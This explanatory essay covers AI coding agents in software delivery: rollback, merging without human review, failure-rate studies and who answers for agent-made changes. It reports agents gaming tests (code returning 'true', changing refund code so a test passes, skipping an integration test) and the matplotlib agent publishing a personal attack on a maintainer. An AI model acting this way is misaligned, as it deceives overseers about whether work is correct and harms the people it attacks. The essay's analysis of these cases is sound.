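Rolling back a release restores the old code but may not undo what the new code changed. If an online shop's new version deleted customer records, the shop needs a backup, and restoring it can lose orders placed since the backup was made. Jason Lemkin recovered his database because Replit's rollback covered data as well as code. A rollback can also cause a second failure if the old code can't read records that the new version saved in a different format.

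Restoring a backup can't recall an email sent to 40,000 customers. The shop can replace a leaked password, but a stranger who has already used it to copy the customer list will still have the list. Releasing the new version to only 1% of customers barely helps with such a leak, because the password could open everyone's records.

Agents may be less prone than people to this mistake. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, searched the code added in 8,933 pull requests for patterns that suggest security flaws. Apparent passwords or keys appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's. But if agents make three times as many changes as people, they will still add more secrets in total. The shop should scan for secrets and block any commit that contains one, since a rollback comes too late.

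Rollback also gets harder as more work comes to depend on a change. AAIF, an industry body for AI agents, describes one agent adding an outside library, another building on it and a third deploying the result before any person understands what has been added. If the library turns out to be malicious, removing it breaks everything the other agents built on it.

### Teams that merge without human review

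OpenAI has described a team that relies unusually heavily on these controls. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, reports that three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product in which the company's agent, Codex, wrote every line. It produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of about 670 lines each. People may review pull requests but don't have to, and the agents often merge their own.

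Codex reviews its own change, has other agents review it, and keeps revising until they approve it. It can start a private copy of the product, reproduce a bug, and record videos of the failure and the fix. Automated checks block code that breaks the project's structural rules. Few other checks can stop a merge, and the team often deals with intermittent test failures in later runs instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive".

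Waiting does hold up a lot of work when agents produce code this fast, but speed alone doesn't make mistakes easy to correct. They were easy to correct here partly because the users were hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers, who can tolerate a broken feature better than a shop's customers can tolerate a double charge. Agents also wrote the tests, release tools and scripts that manage the repository, so the checks weren't independent of the author. Lopopolo estimates the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but gives no failure rate. He also says the team doesn't yet know how coherent such a codebase will stay over the years. The team's engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they gave that job to agents too.

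StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, goes further by forbidding people on its AI team to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). According to StrongDM, people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter, and agents do the rest.

Early on, StrongDM's agents passed narrow tests by writing code that just returned "true". The team responded with scenarios that describe how a customer would use the product, and it often stores them outside the codebase. An AI model estimates what share of the runs through those scenarios would satisfy a user. The team also built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Okta, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to try on the real services.

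Hiding the scenarios is a good answer to the problem that Zhao and colleagues measured. In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), Willison, who visited the team in October 2025, compares the practice to testing by an aggressive outside quality team. But he was surprised to find anyone building security software this way, and he worried about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

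Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology writes the code and checks whether it works. As with AI reviewers, the coding and testing agents can make correlated mistakes, and hidden scenarios don't prevent that. A satisfaction score is also a poor measure of security. If an access system behaves correctly in 99.9% of simulated runs, an attacker will look for the other 0.1%. McCarthy gives no failure or incident rates, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

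Amazon is publicly more cautious about what automated checks can establish. AWS says on its security blog that it combines fixed rules, AI judgement and human review, and warns that agents' code can pass every fixed rule and still do the wrong thing. Amazon also wants to release software quickly. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

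An October memo to Amazon's engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says the company should judge them by long-term outcomes and calls counts of AI use or code changes "deeply flawed". But it concedes that outcomes can be "time delayed, difficult to measure, and hard to isolate". A code change is hard to judge by its results for the same reasons, particularly if it was released only a few days ago.

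### Do agents' changes fail more often?

If agents' changes rarely failed, a team could tolerate weaker controls. The most useful figures would be separate change failure rates for agents and people. RedMonk (2025) describes this rate as failed deployments compared with all deployments. It can't be calculated from public repositories, because they record merges but not what happened in production. Researchers have used substitute measures, and the results conflict.

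Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent pull requests needed a later pull request to fix a fault, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). They counted fixes to the same files within 30 days if an AI model, checked against human judgements, confirmed that the fix corrected the original change.

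This comparison is the most careful of the group, but developers don't assign tasks to agents at random, and the data end in mid-2025, so it covers only older agents. More fixes could also mean that people watched agents' work more closely. In both groups, only half of the fixes found within 30 days came in the first week, so many of these faults would not have been caught during a rollout that reached everyone within a day.

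Kraishan used the same collection of pull requests but counted reversals within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, another coding agent. This is weak evidence that Codex is much safer than a human author, because at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from repositories outside the human sample. Kraishan also counted any later commit to the change's most-edited file whose message looked like a reversal, so some of these commits may have reversed a different change. By Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' measure, Codex had the highest fix rate of the five agents.

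Differences between agents can also come from the size of their changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. The agents seemed to introduce very different numbers of code quality problems, but most of the difference disappeared after adjusting for how much code they had changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

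This is the best evidence that a company can reduce human review without a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence that quality held up, because He and colleagues didn't measure incidents or undetected defects. A team can also respond to a failure by writing a new fix instead of reversing the change, and agents make new fixes easy to produce, so reversals could stay rare while failures increase.

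Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports such an increase in data covering 22,000 developers over two years. The ratio of production incidents to pull requests rose by 242.7% over that period. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* interprets this as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merged change causes an incident. The ratio doesn't establish that, because one change can cause several incidents and some incidents have nothing to do with a recent change. Pull requests also grew by 51%, and more of them merged without review. The figure covers all changes, whoever wrote them, so it can't show that AI-written ones fail more often.

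DORA's surveys are consistent with Faros's findings, though they have the usual limits of surveys. TechTarget reports that in the 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability. DORA measured the fall in different units in 2025, so the two surveys don't show whether the problem is shrinking.

Agents' changes probably needed somewhat more repair than people's in 2025, and there are no good public figures for the latest models. A modest difference in either direction wouldn't settle the argument, because a team can absorb a higher failure rate if it can see and reverse every failure, but may not survive a single failure that it can neither see nor reverse.

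### Which changes still need a decision first

Osmani suggests sorting changes by their risk, the evidence for them and the agent's record, so that some go ahead automatically, some need extra checks, and people decide the rest. He accepts that a team can skip reading code for prototypes and software with no users, but when the stakes are higher, only if the automated checks are strong enough to replace that reading. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on OpenAI's account of nearly the same title, similarly argues that automated checks should direct human attention to where it matters most rather than eliminate it.

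For the shop, the sorting might look like this:

| Change | Would harm show early? | Could the shop undo it? | Must a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of search results | Yes, in clicks and orders | Yes | No |
| Faster code for product pages | Yes, if tests compare old and new output | Yes | No |
| How long the checkout waits for a bank | Only when a bank fails | The code, but not the lost orders | Yes |
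| Tax rates | Perhaps not until an audit | Partly, through refunds | Yes |
| Deleting customer records | Perhaps not for months | Only from a backup | Yes |
| Access to customer data | Perhaps never | No | Yes |
| Tests, monitoring, rollback or limits | No, the edit could hide it | The edit, but not the faults it let through | Yes |

Even in the first two rows, somebody has to choose what the software measures and how much worse a new version can be before the software rolls it back. But the shop can make those choices once for thousands of changes, as it does when it lets Dependabot merge routine updates.

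In the other rows, the person may not need to read the code. For a deletion, Falk could specify which records the agent may remove and how many, and Brandt could check that a recent backup restores properly. The shop can also make the change easier to reverse, for example by having the agent hide duplicate customer records for 60 days instead of deleting them, at first for only a few customers. If someone complains, the shop can restore the records in a minute. Brandt then has to approve only the final deletion, with two months of evidence that nobody needed the records.

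## Who answers for a change that no person wrote?

Suppose Joel Brandt approves the final deletion and a customer turns out to need one of those records. The agent chose which records to delete, Ines Falk set the limits on its choice, and Brandt checked the backup. All three were responsible in some sense, but people use "responsible" to mean at least four different things.

### Four kinds of responsibility

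An agent that deletes a table has caused that change, whether or not it understood what the table was for. An agent can also be the recorded author of a change, which requires only a name in a field or an account on a hosting platform.

An agent will explain anything on request, but that is different from being obliged to explain a change. If Falk owes her colleagues an explanation and gives a bad one, they can reject it and will trust her less, while an agent loses nothing by inventing a reason.

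Only someone with something to lose can bear the consequences. Falk could lose her job, and the shop could lose customers. The shop can also compensate the people it harmed, which few employees could afford to do.

In November's checkout outage, the agent caused the change by choosing thirty seconds and was listed as the commit's author. Falk had to explain the choice, and the shop bore the cost of the lost orders.

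### Why expecting to answer makes people careful

Much of the effect of accountability comes before anything fails. Falk tests a change more thoroughly when she expects to have to explain it to her colleagues if it breaks. This works only if she knows beforehand that she will have to answer for the change, can do something to prevent a failure, and can expect her care to make a noticeable difference.

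If an agent wrote the change and Falk never read it, she can't take care over the code, but she can still decide carefully whether to give the agent the task, what it can access and which tests it must pass. A worried owner might revoke a production password that she would otherwise have left in a file. That could prevent more harm than reading another pull request, although it won't correct a timeout she has never seen.

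The effect also weakens as the number of changes grows. Suppose 1% of changes fail however careful the owner is. If Falk owns two changes a week, she has about one failure a year to explain, and her colleagues will remember it. If she owns a hundred, she has about one a week. Her colleagues will either blame her constantly for failures she couldn't prevent or stop blaming her, and in both cases she has little reason to take more care over the next change.

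### The case for a named owner

There is a good argument for naming a human owner for every change. The owner has a reason to set the agent up carefully and a duty to investigate any failure. People harmed by the change also know whom to contact.

Many open-source projects already require human involvement in AI-assisted contributions. Rahman and colleagues cite a count of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, in which 118 had a policy on AI. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement. The Linux kernel's sign-off rule requires the same of each contributor.

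AI vendors also leave most of the risk with their customers. According to Randall, several large providers will, within limits, defend a customer against claims that generated code infringes intellectual property, but none will cover losses from code that is wrong. He explains that a provider can estimate and cap the cost of infringement claims, whereas the cost of a bad change depends on the customer's business. The shop will therefore usually bear the loss from a bad change, and naming an owner determines who in the shop has to explain it.

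### The moral crumple zone

The strongest objection is that putting Falk's name on a change gives her no control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined who got the blame after several accidents involving automated systems. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system she could barely control, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

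One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they shut off pumps that were cooling it. The control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and they had wrongly inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put off repairs to a pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a newspaper blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

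A feature that Tesla proposed in 2015 is a closer parallel to code review. The car would decide when to change lanes, but the driver would have to approve each change by pressing the turn signal. Brandt's approval of an agent's pull request can work the same way. If he has two minutes and can't realistically refuse, his click mainly determines whom the shop will blame. Amazon's "user error" explanation of the Cost Explorer interruption drew a similar objection, though the engineer there did choose to run the agent.

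Randall describes an incentive that would make this worse. An approver takes the blame if a change fails and gets no credit if it works, so people with influence avoid the job, and the job falls to whoever is least able to refuse. At the shop, that might be the newest developer.

Elish also discusses a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. Investigators had also spent months on the causes before the public heard about the overdoses. A company can do the same by finishing its own investigation before telling anyone that an employee made a mistake.

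Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their news coverage, so it doesn't show how often this happens. She also doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong. Her argument is a good reason to give owners real control rather than to leave changes without owners. If nobody owns a change, people will still look for someone to blame after an outage, and will probably settle on whoever was closest to it.

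### Can a failure be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts, could decide freely and had real alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine meets these conditions fairly well, because the manual describes what the machine will do and she can therefore predict and control it. If the machine does something else, its manufacturer is responsible.

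Learning machines break this arrangement because they change their own rules while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and one day makes an executive wait half an hour on the 34th floor and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed since leaving the factory, and the building's owner couldn't have predicted it either. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and calls such cases a responsibility gap.

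He doesn't think human supervision closes the gap. A supervisor may know less than the machine or be too slow to follow it, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. That last point is too strong for software, because checking a change can take much less time than writing it. But it applies to a team that bought agents because it had too few people to read all the code.

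The argument also applies to agents that edit their own instructions. The shop's agent decided to skip the slow integration test, a rule that neither its vendor nor Falk had chosen.

Kiener (2025) argues the opposite, that harm caused by AI leaves many people responsible. At the shop, somebody let the agent edit its deployment skill, somebody else gave it permission to release code, and a manager may have decided that nobody needed to review its notes. All of them could have predicted that an agent with those permissions would eventually write a bad line, though none could have predicted the specific line about the test.

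Matthias anticipates part of this reply. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats that as a separate matter. He also argues that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, can't settle who is responsible for a particular error. That is reasonable for judging whether Falk deserves blame for one bad line, but the failure rate matters a great deal when a company is deciding what to release. A person who accepts a 1% failure rate has made a choice that is defensible for search results but probably not for refunds.

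Kiener's view has its own practical problem, because each of the people responsible can blame the others. Naming an owner helps by settling who must investigate and explain first, without deciding in advance who deserves the blame. If the investigation finds that everyone acted sensibly, the organization can accept the loss as part of using agents. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through taxes and insurance.

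### What would make the role fair?

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, including "control misalignments". That term fits Falk's position well if she has to answer for changes she can't influence. The shop could look to Matthias's conditions for a possible way to correct the misalignment.

She can know the relevant facts only if she has time to look at them and understands that part of the system. Randall suggests that reviewers should still write code in the part of the system they review, in the same week they review it, because their ability to judge it fades without practice. He would also never make reviewing anyone's whole job. Both suggestions seem just as sensible for owners.

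An owner has real alternatives only if she can refuse a change or switch off the agent without being punished for the delay. A written right to refuse is weak evidence of this, so the shop should check whether any owner has recently used it and what happened to her afterwards.

Falk's time limits how many changes she can own. If she has six hours a week and needs twenty minutes to understand each change, she can take on 18 a week. But she remains answerable for each change after reviewing it, and after six months she would be answerable for 468. She can't remember the reasons for all of them, so she needs either complete logs or a much lower limit.

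If Falk's manager gives her a hundred changes a week, the manager has taken away her chance to understand them and should answer for the ones she couldn't read.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

All of this assumes that somebody knows who runs the agent, but in February 2026 the volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library, didn't know.

On 10 February, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to make some of matplotlib's code slightly faster. In its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent describes first using a script that replaced all 52 uses of one function across 20 files. The automated checks failed almost immediately. The agent evidently narrowed the change, because Longterm Wiki describes a pull request that altered three files, with a reported 36% speedup.

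Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the incident, that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had written up this task to help new programmers learn. He knew from its website that he was dealing with an agent. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh by name and, as Willison (2026) reported at the time, accused him of prejudice.

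Matplotlib's release controls kept the code out, and the maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile to be worth having. The harm happened on a public blog, where matplotlib's approval rules did not apply.

For six days, nobody admitted to running the agent. Shambaugh publicly asked people running agents on OpenClaw, the open-source software this agent used, to check whether it was theirs. Its operator then came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated machine. The operator switched it between models from several providers, so no single provider could see everything it was doing.

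The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, fix bugs, open pull requests and respond to comments. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before the agent published it, and said that after the bad reaction they told the agent to be more professional.

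Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. Activity records support the first explanation, because the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. But he points out that the operator is unverifiable and could have made up the whole story.

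Even if the operator was honest, they couldn't fully explain what happened. The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down", and the operator didn't know when it had appeared. The agent could edit the instruction file, so either of them might have written the line. That is another reason to keep dated copies of an agent's instructions.

The operator could have required approval before the agent published anything, or switched it off when the attack appeared. A comment posted from the agent's account argued that an operator, unlike a boss, can't retrain or dismiss a subordinate, and asked what an operator could do beyond adding a note to the prompt. Even if the operator didn't choose the words, they let the agent publish without review and kept it running for six days afterwards. That is enough to hold them responsible for much of the harm, so this wasn't a responsibility gap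 in Matthias's sense.

There was no way to make the operator answer for the agent's actions. Shambaugh could close the pull request and publish his own version of events. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The account soon went inactive, but the operator stayed anonymous and apparently faced no penalty. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable, let people trace agents to their owners, and require platforms to enforce both.

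He contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which covered the story using quotes that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. An AI system produced falsehoods about Shambaugh in both cases, but only Ars Technica risked its reputation with readers.

### Choosing an owner for a scheduled agent

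The shop can lose track of who should answer for an agent, even though it knows who its employees are. Suppose Falk sets up an agent in June to repair failing tests every night, and moves to another team in September. One night in February, the agent gets a failing test to pass by changing the refund code. Brandt approves the change the next morning, and customers start receiving their refunds twice.

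| Possible owner | What they can usually answer for | What happens with the nightly repair |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Why someone wanted the change | Nobody requested it. Falk wrote the prompt eight months ago and may have lost access to the agent |
| Approver | Why the change seemed acceptable | Brandt can explain his review, but not why the agent had this task. With automatic merging, there would be no approver |
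| Team that runs the agent | Its schedule, instructions, permissions and logs | The team can stop it at once, but may not understand refunds |
| Vendor | The model and the software around it | The vendor doesn't know the shop's refund rules, and its contract probably excludes the loss |

The requester is the best owner of a one-off change, because she knows what she wanted and can check whether she got it. For scheduled work, the nearest equivalent is the person who created the schedule, but she is a good owner only while she still looks after it.

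Brandt should answer for his review, including whether he read the refund code. If he were made the owner of the whole change, he would be blamed for failures he had little control over, because he didn't choose the agent's task and can't change its instructions.

The vendor controls the model, so it may be responsible for some of the agent's changes. Under Matthias's rule for ordinary machines, a manufacturer is responsible when its product departs from the specification. That would cover an agent whose software ignored a permission limit that the vendor had promised to enforce. But no specification describes what a general coding agent will do about a failing refund test. The matplotlib agent's operator also used several vendors' models, so it might be unclear which vendor is responsible.

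That leaves the team that runs the agent, which can limit its permissions, keep its logs and turn it off. The shop should still name one person on the team, because people take less care when they share the blame. That person should be senior enough to stop the agent without asking permission. Randall thinks companies may eventually approve the process that produces a kind of change instead of each change, and approve it again whenever the process changes. He has little confidence in this prediction, and warns that approving a whole process could also fall to whoever is least able to refuse.

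The shop can store the owner's name with the schedule and have the agent pause when that person changes jobs. The nightly repairs would then have stopped in September until someone read Falk's prompt and agreed to answer for it.
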